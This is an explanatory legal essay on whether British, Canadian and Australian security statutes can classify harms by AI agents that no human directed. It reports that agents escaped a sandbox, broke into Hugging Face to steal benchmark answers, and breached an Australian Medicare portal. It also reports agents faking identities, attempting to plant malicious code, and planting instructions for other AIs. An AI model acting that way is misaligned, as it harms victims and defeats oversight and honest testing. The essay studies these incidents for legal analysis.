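# Can national security law classify harms from AI agents acting without a directing human?

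## What a national security classification decides

National security law is the set of statutes a state uses to investigate and counter threats to the country as a whole. In the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and the United States, its core is twentieth-century intelligence statutes, which describe threats mostly by who is behind them, such as spies, saboteurs, terrorists or foreign states. These descriptions are a poor fit for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue tasks by taking actions themselves, such as running code or logging in to websites. In 2026 AI agents broke into computer systems, including an Australian government portal for Medicare data, without a directing human, meaning a person who ordered or intended the harmful act itself. People had still built the agents, started them or were responsible for them, and much of the legal difficulty comes from the difference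 between what those people wanted and what the agents did.

In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, Director General of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned in an annual speech on threats about autonomous AI systems that escape human control. In remarks quoted in a House of Lords Library briefing, he said that AI may never "mean" harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. A security agency that agrees still needs legal authority to act.

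### From definition to oversight

Suppose a foreign intelligence officer persuades a clerk in a British ministry to copy files from its network. MI5's authority to respond begins with a threat definition, the clause in an intelligence statute that sets out which dangers the agency is meant to address. In the UK's *Security Service Act 1989*, that clause covers protecting national security, particularly against espionage, terrorism, sabotage, the agents of foreign powers and attempts to bring down parliamentary democracy. Copying government files for a foreign state is clearly espionage, so the case falls within MI5's remit and is not just a matter for the ministry's personnel office.

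The definition sets the agency's mandate, meaning the matters the statute allows it to deal with, before any question of particular powers arises. MI5 says it can act only to carry out the functions that Parliament set. In the clerk's case, the mandate lets officers open a file, assign staff and warn the ministry. An agency need not use its whole mandate. The 1989 Act also allows MI5 to investigate subversion and serious crime, but MI5 no longer investigates either.

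MI5 needs separate approval to use intrusive powers, even when a case falls within its mandate. MI5's *Law and Governance* explains that designated people inside the service can approve the recruitment of an informant, the acquisition of communications data and the less intrusive kinds of covert surveillance. To read the clerk's email or bug a flat, officers need a warrant signed by a Secretary of State and approved by a Judicial Commissioner. Both must find the intrusion necessary and proportionate for national security or another of MI5's statutory functions. MI5 staff have no power of arrest, even with a warrant, so the police would have to make any arrest of the clerk.

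Oversight is the last stage, though the Judicial Commissioner reviews each warrant before the microphone goes in. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office audits and inspects afterwards, a committee of Parliament scrutinises the service, and anyone who suspects improper treatment can complain to a tribunal. The overseers, too, judge what officers did against the functions in the statute. A gap in the definition therefore affects every stage. If no part of the definition covers a harm, a warrant has no lawful purpose, however bad the damage. Canada's Security Intelligence Review Committee, the former watchdog over the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), came to the same view after five years of experience. In *Amending the CSIS Act*, it told Parliament that everything in the agency's statute depends on the definition of threats.

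The police, regulators and the ministry's own technicians do not depend on this chain. If a harm falls outside the definition, the state loses the use of its security service, which is a serious loss, but these other bodies can still respond.

### Four words for harm

Espionage is obtaining secrets, usually for another state. Sabotage is deliberate damage to things a country relies on, which now include software. According to *Espionage, Sabotage and Foreign Interference*, a guide on the legal information site AustLII, Australia's sabotage offences even cover conduct that leaves software open to unauthorised access, if the offender intends to prejudice national security or advantage a foreign country, or is reckless about doing either.

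Subversion means working to overthrow or undermine a system of government, typically from within. Douglas Hurd, as British Home Secretary, said the test was whether there was a deliberate intention to undermine parliamentary democracy and whether it posed a real threat to the nation. MI5 holds that the 1989 Act made this test law. Foreign interference is another country's hidden, dishonest or threatening meddling in a nation's decisions. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Defining foreign interference* distinguishes it from foreign influence, the open lobbying that every government does, including Australia's.

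These harms have little in common except that someone with a goal is behind each one. Even incidental words in the definitions imply a mind. For example, the Security Intelligence Review Committee read "deceptive" in the Canadian definition as implying a deceiver who knows a statement is false or intends it to mislead.

### Why the drafters wrote about people and states

Part of the explanation is that MI5, which began in 1909 as half of a bureau set up to counter German espionage, faced only human opponents for the next eighty years.

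The agencies' own conduct explains the rest. In December 1977 the security service of Canada's federal police kept a name index of 1,300,000 entries, representing 800,000 files on individuals. The McDonald Commission, which investigated the service, reported in the Government of Canada's *Information Collection Methods* (1981) that officers had run a programme to collect information on homosexuals and had opened files on all Canadians who travelled to Soviet bloc countries. Many thousands of these people were not even possible threats. The commission thought that a rule allowing officers to collect whatever related to the agency's mandate could justify almost anything. Except for security vetting and protecting classified information, it wanted the agency to keep a file on a person only if there was reason to suspect involvement in activities that Parliament had defined as threats. Parliament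 defined those threats in 1984, when it created CSIS. The definition in the Parliament of Canada's *Canadian Security Intelligence Service Act* (1985), the consolidated text of the 1984 statute, excludes lawful advocacy, protest or dissent unless it accompanies one of the listed activities.

Australia had a similar history. *Keeping Australians and their civil liberties safe* (The Strategist, 2020) recounts how the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO) came to confuse legitimate left-wing dissent with pro-communist subversion during the 1950s and 1960s. A Labor Party conference fell one vote short of adopting ASIO's abolition as policy. Gough Whitlam's government instead appointed a royal commission under Justice Robert Hope, who set out new legislation for the whole intelligence system. In Britain, the pressure to treat dissent as subversion often came from higher up in government.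 Andrew, in *The threat of subversion*, quotes a future head of MI5 complaining in 1977 of senior officials' natural tendency to equate subversion with activity that threatens a government's policies. A statutory test of deliberate intention gives an agency a legal reason to refuse a minister who wants a strike treated as subversion. The United States Congress also denied the CIA law enforcement powers and internal security functions, a prohibition that the Rockefeller Commission, a presidential inquiry of 1975, considered integral to the agency's authority.

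Proposals from Canada's Security Intelligence Review Committee suggest that references to people and their purposes have limited national security classifications. The committee wanted to repeal the subversion clause and narrow "foreign influenced" activities to "foreign directed" ones. Its strongest criticism was of the phrase "detrimental to the interests of Canada", which describes a result without naming an actor. The committee called the phrase almost wholly subjective, noting that patriotic Canadians had just disagreed about the country's interests in the debate over free trade. Anyone who removes the references to people and purposes to accommodate AI agents therefore has to add another limit.

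Britain's National Security Act 2023 kept to the older pattern. Hall (2025), in *State Threats Legislation in 2024*, the statutory review of the Act, writes that it penalises types of threat, such as spying, sabotage and foreign interference, without identifying a single target harm behind them. Hall argues that criminal law built on a vague notion of national security would be far from certain and so contrary to general principle. Hall still finds that the new offences and powers extend well into journalism, protest and political activity.

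### Looking, prosecuting, stopping, paying

People often speak of an incident as "a national security matter" as if that settled what happens next. It settles at most part of it, because there are four separate questions:

1. May an agency look into it?
2. Is it a crime?
3. May the state stop it?
4. Who pays for the damage?

The case of the copied files shows that these questions can have different answers. Suppose the officer who recruited the clerk is an accredited diplomat. MI5 may investigate because this is espionage. The conduct is criminal, but the police cannot arrest the diplomat and prosecutors cannot bring charges unless the sending state waives immunity. Hall notes that this immunity does not protect a co-conspirator such as the clerk. The government can end the diplomat's involvement by expelling them. The ministry probably pays for its own repairs, because MI5's mandate does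 not provide for compensation.

Investigating has the lowest threshold. The McDonald Commission thought it unreasonable to demand "reasonable and probable grounds" before an agency collects any information, since it has to start somewhere. Many years later, a Canadian parliamentary committee considered writing intent into the CSIS threat definition. A CSIS witness replied that intent is a concept for prosecution, and that the service investigates a suspected threat to find out the intent (testimony on openparliament.ca). If officers had to know the intent first, they might act too late. The argument carries over well to a break-in by an AI agent. On the first day nobody knows whether a hostile state was directing it, and that uncertainty is itself a reason to investigate. It is harder to say whether the agency may continue once it finds that nobody was directing the AI agent.

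A crime normally requires a fault element, which is a state of mind such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. The prosecution must also prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, whereas an intelligence officer can open a file without meeting that standard.

Disrupting a threat requires separate legal authority from investigating one. A witness told a Canadian House of Commons committee that CSIS originally had no mandate to reduce threats and could only watch and report. When Parliament later discussed giving it a power to disrupt, one member was told in reply to a question that the power would use the same definition as investigations, according to the record on openparliament.ca. In Canada, then, one clause governs both investigation and disruption. Neither requires a conviction, and nor do some British measures that let ministers restrict people whom they believe to be involved in terrorism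 but cannot prosecute or deport.

Compensation is mostly a matter for private law, where a claimant need only prove their case on the balance of probabilities. A company may owe compensation for an incident that involved no crime and no threat to national security.

### Actors, events and an object that acts

Each of these questions has legal conditions, or triggers, which can be actor-based or event-based. An actor-based trigger depends on who did something or why, while an event-based trigger depends on what happened or may happen, regardless of who or what caused it. A fire crew's power to enter a burning building has an event-based trigger because it applies whether lightning, bad wiring or an arsonist started the fire. A charge of arson has an actor-based trigger because the prosecutor must show that a person set the fire and with what state of mind.

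Many rules set conditions on both the event and the actor, and all of them must be met. Sabotage, for example, requires damage and also a purpose or recklessness on the actor's part. Even provisions that seem to concern outcomes can include a condition about the actor. One of MI5's functions is to safeguard Britain's economic well-being, but only against threats from the actions or intentions of *persons* outside the British Isles.

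An AI agent is not a person in any of the four countries. Legal systems distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which do not. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that AI systems were legally objects everywhere the law had ruled on the matter. When an object does harm, courts normally trace responsibility back to a subject, such as the owner of a dog or the manufacturer of a car. If they find none, the event is an "act of god". A court can take control of an object without holding it responsible, as in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), where the wine was nominally the defendant.

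Treating an AI agent as an object works when a human directs it. If the foreign officer had used an AI agent to copy the files, the agent would be a tool, like a camera, and the officer would be a spy. Without the officer, the act can be traced only to a developer or operator who did not want it to happen. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives a similar example from criminal law. A company lets an AI system write to investors with no human checking, and the system learns that false statements win more business. Nobody can prosecute the system, and what it "knew" is irrelevant. To convict the company of the relevant fraud offence, a prosecutor must show that the company knew of the false statement, or that it was aware of the risk and unreasonably took it.

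Private law can also leave victims without a remedy. The same paper describes a hypothetical domestic robot that was thoroughly tested but injures an infant for reasons nobody can establish. Some harm of that sort is foreseeable wherever robots operate near infants, but a maker who took every reasonable precaution has breached no duty, and the family may recover nothing. The Law Commission does not regard every such gap as a defect. Much of the harm humans cause also carries no civil or criminal liability, so the question is whether a particular gap is tolerable.

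One radical remedy would be to make some AI systems legal persons. The Law Commission says legal personality might fill liability gaps but might also shield developers from claims. Alexander and colleagues think it is adequate to treat the systems of 2025 as legal objects, and reserve personhood for more human-like successors. Personhood would have a limited effect in national security law. It would create a defendant, but that defendant would still not be a spy, because it would have no foreign state behind it and perhaps no purpose that a court could recognise. MI5's *Introduction to Cyber* lists the hostile actors in cyberspace as foreign states, criminals, "hacktivist" groups and terrorists. An agent that nobody directed belongs to none of these groups, with or without legal personality.

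An official classifying such an incident should first establish the facts, especially whose act it was. If a human directed the agent, familiar law applies. If not, the official should check whether the incident falls within the agency's mandate and, if it doesn't, refer the case elsewhere before doing anything more. The next step is to consider whether the people around the agent committed an offence, given what they knew. If no offence fits, the official should turn to statutes triggered by events, which may apply without any finding about intention. The official should choose a power to investigate, disrupt or shut down the agent only after these steps, because the available powers depend on which law applies. In an emergency, the official may have to act on a provisional answer and correct it later. Amending the law comes last, once the earlier steps have shown which condition failed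 and whether another law already covers the harm.

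## Establishing whether a human directed the harm

Attribution means establishing, in fact or in law, whose act something was. With an AI agent, this depends largely on what the people behind the agent asked it to do, and officials can take a long time to find that out. An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, and the company told the Australian government 83 days later.

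### Five cases

A workable test grades an incident by how closely the harm matches what some human wanted:

1. A state or person ordered the act. Someone picked the target or the harm and used the agent to bring it about.
2. A person misused the agent. Someone gave it a wrongful aim, such as stealing money, and left it to find the victim and the method.
3. An operator set a lawful task and the agent chose harmful means.
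4. The source is unknown. The victim can see what happened but not who was running the agent, or what that operator had asked for.
5. Nobody runs the agent any more. Its operator has abandoned it or can no longer stop it, and no human instruction covers what it now does.

A human directed the harm if someone ordered the act or misused the agent, although in a misuse case lawyers may argue about how much of the harm that person intended. If the task was lawful, the agent had an operator but no directing human. "Source unknown" describes the evidence rather than a type of event, so investigators should reclassify the incident as soon as the records allow.

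The grade does not depend on how much of the work the agent did. A state has still ordered a break-in even if software carries out nine-tenths of it. The operator's identity alone does not determine the grade either. A government laboratory can run a test that goes wrong just as a company can, and one did in July 2026.

An incident belongs in the first case if the agent caused the harm by following human instructions, however long it had been running alone. For example, if a state releases an agent with instructions to damage power stations and then cuts its link to the agent, any damage the agent does to them a year later still results from those instructions.

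### Prompts, logs, accounts and payments

Payments and accounts help investigators identify who was running an agent, while prompts and logs help them work out what that operator wanted. Investigators need both kinds of evidence because a named operator may have ordered the harm, misused the agent or merely set it a lawful task.

Running a capable agent takes a lot of processor time, which somebody normally pays for. A cloud provider's billing records can lead investigators to a customer even when the victim's systems contain no evidence of who ran the agent. Payment is also the most practical sign that an agent still has an operator. However, it proves little about purpose, and a state can pay through a contractor.

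Online accounts can mislead investigators about who was acting. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to sort out some misleading accounts. According to its *Incident Report*, one agent created several fake identities, and other agents later found and used accounts it had left behind. An investigator who saw only those accounts could easily have inferred that a group of people was behind them. Agents also use other people's credentials, in which case the account holder is probably another victim.

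A prompt is the instruction that starts an agent on its task, and it is the closest thing to a record of what the operator wanted. Investigators have to read it in context, including any safeguards the operator had switched off. Laboratories regularly tell agents to attack simulated networks to measure what they can do, so an instruction to break into a system may be innocent if the operator meant a dummy system. An outsider can also hide commands in text that the agent reads (prompt injection), and the outsider is then the directing human. One of the agents in the AISI tests tried to plant such commands for other AI systems, so a hidden instruction may also come from another agent that nobody directed.

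Logs record an agent's actions step by step, often with its written reasoning. They can show when the harmful step first appeared and whether a person approved it. The victim's own logs are much weaker evidence of this. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reconstructed more than 17,000 of an intruder's actions within hours, according to Free Press Journal's *Explained*. But at first it could attribute the break-in only to an "external AI agent", although it reportedly suspected a leading AI laboratory. *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that commercial AI models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

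The operator holds most of the records that settle whether a human directed the harm, and also has the strongest interest in how others interpret them.

### The incidents of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a group probably sponsored by the Chinese state. AI agents carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. This is still the easiest of the incidents to classify. It belongs in the first case because the group used the agents as tools to obtain other people's secrets. Even if Anthropic was wrong about the sponsor, somebody ordered the intrusions, and the doubt would be about which foreign power, if any, sponsored them.

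The break-in at Hugging Face looked similar from the victim's side. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent tries to turn each of hundreds of real software vulnerabilities into a working attack. The test environment was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw, broke into Hugging Face and took benchmark solutions from its live systems, which was a quick way to get a high score. In its technical report, OpenAI described these actions as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the evaluation.

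That account is self-interested, but the facts support it. Stolen answers ruin a test, so it is hard to see why anyone at OpenAI would have ordered the theft. The incident therefore belongs in the third case, although the public first saw it as the fourth, because the press was reporting a breach by an unidentified agent on 20 July and OpenAI did not come forward until 21 July. OpenAI also disclosed that agents had been communicating with one another in unexpected ways since May and had caused an outage in its internal systems in early July. These warnings bear on what the company should have foreseen, and so on any criminal liability, but they do not make it a directing human.

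AISI's incident occurred in the same month, between 25 and 28 July. Its staff were comparing two simulated networks and ran seven models on them, 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by one agent. In the worst sequence, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used its fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

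The operator here, AISI, was part of the British state, and it had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. But it had set a challenge on a simulated network, and nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. This explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. This incident therefore also belongs in the third case, although a lawyer who assumed that a state had ordered the behaviour because a state agency was running the agent would have put it in the first.

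Of all the agents, the Medicare agent had the most innocent task, which was to research medical spending for OpenAI. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the break-in to around 4 to 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States). Its timeline is based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later reported that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records or credentials. Based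 on what OpenAI has disclosed, the incident belongs in the third case.

Other government systems besides Medicare were involved. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for unauthorised access to Australian government websites. The company also disclosed that its agents had interacted with several United States government websites in unexpected ways, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026). Former officials had warned about unintended intrusions into government systems as recently as August, according to DiMolfetta's *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites* (2026). The unexpected interactions may not have been break-ins, so it is hard to judge how serious the American contacts were without more detail.

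The classification of a case can change while the harm is still happening, as an episode at Anthropic shows. In the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, the researcher Cory Alpert recounts that in August 2026 Anthropic caught its own agents attacking another organisation's infrastructure. The attacks continued for hours after the company's logs showed that the target was out of bounds. If nobody was reading the logs, this was a lawful task carried out by harmful means. Had an employee read them and let the agents continue, the case would have started to look like a person misusing an agent.

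The attempted hack of a Canadian government website belongs in the fourth case. Transluce, an AI research firm, found that a Portuguese web archive had captured 899 requests to the collection search of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June 2026. The requests included a series of crude and apparently unsuccessful hacking attempts. CP24's *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the tactics resembled earlier activity that Transluce had attributed to OpenAI, but that the firm did not confidently attribute these attempts to the company. OpenAI was reviewing the findings, and Canada's cyber security centre saw no sign of a compromise. Similar tactics are weak evidence of who ran the agents, since two operators can use the same model and get the same behavior. If OpenAI's records contain the runs, the incident will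 probably move to the third case. If they do not, Canadian officials will have the web archive's traffic records but no identified operator to question.

### An agent that nobody runs

In 2026, every agent whose source is known had an operator, and the unidentified agents in the Canadian case probably did too. The fifth case is therefore a projection, the extreme form of loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its operator's instructions and the operator cannot readily stop or correct it. AISI's agents acted outside the scope of their task, but staff ended every run within an hour of the alarm.

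Much simpler software has already spread beyond its makers' control. The Morris worm, a self-copying program released in November 1988, infected thousands of computers within a day, roughly a tenth of those then on the internet. Stuxnet, built to damage Iranian nuclear facilities, spread to computers in several other countries. Unlike these programs, the agents of 2026 could change their plans, and in the AISI tests they continued unsanctioned activity over several days and left material that other agents used.

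For some years, the length of task that agents can complete alone also doubled about every seven months in software engineering and about every eight in cyber operations. A simple extrapolation suggested that agents able to run months-long operations unaided would arrive between 2028 and 2030. Such estimates are rough, but progress in 2026 gives little reason to expect later dates.

The argument against the projection is that surviving without an operator is harder than breaking into a system. The agent would have to secure its own computing and money, keep itself working and withstand attempts to shut it down. The agents in the known incidents ran on machines that their operators controlled and could switch off. The fifth case still gives legislators a reason to check that a new law does not assume there is an operator. Officials handling a live incident should accept this explanation only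 after ruling out the others, because it is hard to tell from outside whether there is no operator or the operator has not yet come forward.

### How Australia handled the Medicare incident

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare break-in internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, about a "security vulnerability", using an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email, Information Age reports.

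Most of this would have been reasonable for a bug report. The email did include the more important fact, that an OpenAI model had found and used a way to make a government server carry out its instructions. But a team that handles vulnerabilities wants to know whether one exists and how to fix it. Someone else normally investigates who exploited it and on whose orders.

*Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a review of the episode and that the government backed the review's 18 recommendations in November. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found that incident processes were well designed and tested for malicious cyber activity but "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind".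 Officials were unsure whether, and how far, the incident was novel, so the government did not consider its wider policy, regulatory and strategic implications early on. The review also judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate.

Australia treated an intrusion by a foreign company's agent as a flaw in a website, though one might have expected the opposite error of mistaking an accident for an attack. A procedure built around malice works like an actor-based trigger, even though no statute is involved. If nobody meant harm, the incident tends to be handled as routine technical work, and the people who deal with foreign governments and companies hear about it late. Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the policy group Good Ancestors had warned in *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* that the country risked meeting AI incidents with frameworks designed for different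 threats and no clear authority to respond.

The nine-day delay did little harm this time. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told journalists there had been no "broader compromises" of the country's network. The same delay would have been far too long if the agent had been more destructive.

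The labels still did not match when the incident became public. iTnews' headline, *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*, used a verb that suggests spying. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, published on 24 September, referred to "mis-aligned activity during an internet research task". The official wording is closer to the third case. It also follows OpenAI's account of what the agent was doing, when the review had only just begun.

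### Accidents read as attacks, and attacks passed off as accidents

If Australian analysts had spotted the intrusion in June, with no email from OpenAI to explain it, they would have seen an unknown party probe one government health body, break into another and leave a file on its server. On that evidence, many would reasonably have suspected a foreign intelligence service of doing reconnaissance.

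Alpert, writing for the Lowy Institute, notes that nothing suggests Washington or OpenAI ordered the intrusion. He argues that if the source had been a Russian or Chinese entity, Australia would "rightfully assume" a deliberate political choice. That assumption is hard to defend after the incidents of 2026. A Chinese laboratory's research agent can overstep just as an American one can, and Beijing might know as little about it as Washington apparently knew about the Medicare agent.

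Time pressure makes the mistake more dangerous. Australia had weeks to look into the Medicare intrusion, but leaders in an acute crisis may have minutes. Alpert describes a near miss in September 2026, when American forces were preparing to intercept a ship in the Middle East that they believed was carrying Chinese nuclear weapon components. Officials discovered in time that the belief came from an intelligence assessment a chatbot had made up. The parallel is loose because no agent had attacked anyone, but tracing the alarm to its source before acting on it prevented a clash.

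The opposite mistake is to accept too readily that an agent acted on its own. Many governments already run cyber operations through contractors and proxies so that they can deny involvement, and a runaway agent would give them another excuse. A hacking test is especially good cover because its prompts and disabled safeguards look much the same whether or not the operator hoped the agent would reach a real target. Mishcon de Reya raises a related worry about hostile actors who pose as well-meaning security testers. Nothing disclosed about the 2026 incidents suggests such a pretence, though most of the evidence about OpenAI's agents comes from OpenAI.

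Some evidence is harder to fake than a statement of regret. Prompts and logs count for more if an outsider can confirm that they date from before the incident. Use of the stolen data suggests intent, since an operator who had an accident has no reason to use it. Prompt reporting also helps an operator's case. AISI contained its incident within about an hour and notified GitHub, where the agent had been active. It also published its findings and planned an independent review by the evaluation group METR. OpenAI first notified Australia four weeks after its own staff had written up the incident. That delay does not suggest a hidden order, but it would have looked much worse coming from a company in a hostile state. One stray agent is believable, but if data from a laboratory's incidents keeps reaching the same foreign ministry, the incidents are probably deliberate.

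An official should first classify an unexplained intrusion as "source unknown" and request the same records whether the suspected operator is in a friendly country or a hostile one. The official should reclassify the incident only when those records, or equally good evidence from elsewhere, support the change. An operator's refusal to hand over the records is a good reason to keep investigating, but it does not prove that anyone ordered the harm.

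## Reading the threat definitions in British, Canadian and Australian intelligence law

While an official waits for an operator's records, the security service has to decide whether it may work on the incident. That depends on the threat definition in its statute, and sometimes on a single word. The British, Canadian and Australian definitions list many of the same dangers, but a harm that nobody intended fits the British one much more easily than the other two.

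### The three clauses

Section 1 of the *Security Service Act 1989* gives MI5 the function of protecting national security "and, in particular," protecting it against espionage, terrorism, sabotage, the activities of foreign powers' agents and attempts to bring down parliamentary democracy. The words "in particular" make the list a set of examples, so MI5 can also work on unlisted threats to national security, a term the Act leaves undefined. If only threats of the listed kinds counted, "in particular" would be almost pointless, although a lawyer might object with some force that general words take their meaning from the examples beside them, and that all of these examples involve hostile people.

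The British clause mentions intention in only one of its examples, actions "intended to overthrow or undermine" parliamentary democracy. It sets no express test of purpose for espionage, sabotage or the activities of foreign agents.

MI5 has two further functions. It safeguards the country's economic well-being against threats from the "actions or intentions" of persons outside the British Islands. Because of the "or", actions can be enough without any intent to harm, and "person" in a British statute normally includes a company, so this function can cover a foreign company that meant no harm. MI5 also supports the police and the National Crime Agency in preventing and detecting serious crime. Detecting a crime includes establishing who committed it and for what purpose, under a definition that the 1989 Act borrows from a later statute. This function would suit an unexplained intrusion well,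 but it requires a suspected crime, and MI5 does not currently investigate serious crime.

Canada's definition is in section 2 of the *Canadian Security Intelligence Service Act*. It begins "threats to the security of Canada means", so the list is closed. It has four paragraphs:

- (a) espionage or sabotage that is against Canada or detrimental to its interests, and activities directed toward or supporting it;
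- (b) foreign influenced activities that are detrimental to Canada's interests and are clandestine, deceptive or threatening to a person;
- (c) activities directed toward or supporting serious violence against people or property for a political, religious or ideological objective;
- (d) activities directed toward undermining the system of government by covert unlawful acts, or aimed at its violent overthrow.

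The Canadian definition refers to "activities" in each of its four paragraphs without specifying whose. Taken alone, the word could cover what a machine does. But three of the paragraphs also contain "directed toward" or "for the purpose of", which are much harder to apply to a machine. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service has also tended to describe its work in terms of people. In an older public account of its mandate, it explained that the information it gathers must concern "individuals or organizations suspected" of threatening activities. But section 12 of the statute, which governs collection, refers only to suspected activities.

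Australia defines "security" in section 4 of the *Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Act 1979*. In the official compilation of 30 November 2024, the term covers protecting the country and its people from espionage, sabotage, politically motivated violence, the promotion of communal violence, attacks on Australia's defence system and acts of foreign interference. It also covers protecting Australia's territorial and border integrity from serious threats, and meeting responsibilities to foreign countries on any of these matters. This list is closed too. Only espionage and sabotage have the same names as in the original 1979 Act, which also listed subversion, terrorism and "active measures of foreign intervention".

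The *Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Act 1979* leaves espionage and sabotage undefined but defines most of the other terms. An attack on the defence system must be both intended and likely to obstruct the Defence Force or other defence work. Politically motivated violence includes harmful acts "intended or likely" to achieve a political objective. Foreign interference means certain activities relating to Australia that a foreign power carries on, directs, subsidises or actively collaborates in, or that someone undertakes on its behalf.

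The border clause mentions neither an actor nor a purpose, which makes it the closest thing to an event-based trigger in the three definitions. But the Australian Parliament added it with people smuggling in mind, and applying it to an intrusion just because the data crossed a border would stretch its meaning considerably.

| Question | United Kingdom | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the list closed? | No. The named threats are examples of threats to national security. | Yes. There are four paragraphs. | Yes. There are six named harms, plus border integrity and related duties to foreign countries. |
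| Must a human have acted? | Not expressly for national security. Economic threats must come from "persons", which includes companies. | Not expressly, though most of the wording assumes someone with an aim. | Not expressly for espionage, sabotage or border threats. Foreign interference needs a foreign power. |
| Must there be a purpose? | Yes for undermining democracy, and by implication for terrorism. Disputed for espionage and sabotage. | Yes in (c) and for most of (d). Not expressly in (b). Disputed in (a). | Yes for attacks on the defence system. Not for border threats or for some foreign interference. Disputed for espionage and sabotage. |
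| Must there be a foreign link? | Only for agents of foreign powers and economic threats. | Only in (b). | Only for foreign interference and duties to foreign countries. |

None of the three clauses expressly limits the agency to harms directed by a human. In Canada and Australia, however, an undirected harm must still match one of the named threats.

### The Medicare intrusion under each definition

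Suppose the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal had broken into a similar government portal in each country. Suppose also that officials already know that the agent was researching medical spending and that nobody had told it to break in, as OpenAI later disclosed.

ASIO would probably have no mandate. The agent read program files and left a small test file, which is hardly damage, so its conduct would not be sabotage even on a generous reading. The intrusion was neither violent nor connected with defence. OpenAI is a foreign company, but the Act defines a foreign power as a foreign government, a body directed or controlled by one, or a foreign political organisation. The agent did take non-public data from a government without permission, but this would probably not be espionage, because it took the data for a study and nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted to use it against Australia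 or pass it to another state.

The Canadian answer is closer because of paragraph (b). Parliament wrote "foreign state" in paragraph (c) but only "foreign influenced" in paragraph (b), so an American company's activities might qualify. Breaking into a government server is arguably detrimental to Canada's interests. The activity must also be clandestine, deceptive or threatening to someone. An intrusion that the government learns about 83 days later was certainly hidden from it, but "clandestine" usually implies that someone wanted to hide it. CSIS would also be reading the paragraph more broadly than it did in its own older account, which summarised the threat as "clandestine activities by foreign governments".

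Because the British list of threats is open, MI5 would only have to decide whether the intrusion threatened national security, without fitting it under a heading. With no sign that the agent had reached patient records, it barely did. MI5's economic function would not help either, because the country's economy would be no worse off. But the agent had made a government server carry out its instructions, and the same technique might work on a more sensitive system. MI5 could reasonably look at the technique for that reason, even if it took no further interest in the stolen statistics. Under the open list, the argument is therefore about seriousness rather than intention, and seriousness is easier to argue about when the actor is an AI agent.

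### Espionage and sabotage that nobody intended

Much of the difficulty in Canada and Australia arises because "espionage" and "sabotage" are undefined. If these words can describe conduct that no human intended, CSIS and ASIO have a mandate for the worst incidents. Otherwise, both agencies will usually have to leave undirected harms to others.

The first argument for the broad reading is that all three legislatures stated a purpose requirement elsewhere in their definitions but not for espionage or sabotage. The Canadian text particularly supports this reading because it covers espionage or sabotage that is either "against Canada" or merely detrimental to Canada's interests, and the second alternative describes a result.

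A mandate also needs less justification than a conviction because it only allows an agency to start work, and an accidental blackout can do a town as much harm as a deliberate one. Recklessness is enough for some Australian sabotage offences, so it would be odd if ASIO's mandate required an intention to do harm.

The AISI agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Anyone who saw only the agent's behaviour would call it attempted sabotage, and an agent may even set out its plan in its written reasoning.

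The main objection is that "espionage" and "sabotage" already include a purpose in their ordinary meaning. A digger driver who causes an outage by accidentally cutting a cable is not a saboteur, and a clerk who receives a secret file by mistake is not a spy. On this view, the drafters added words of purpose to "actions" and "activities" because those terms are neutral, and left them off "espionage" and "sabotage" because they would have been redundant.

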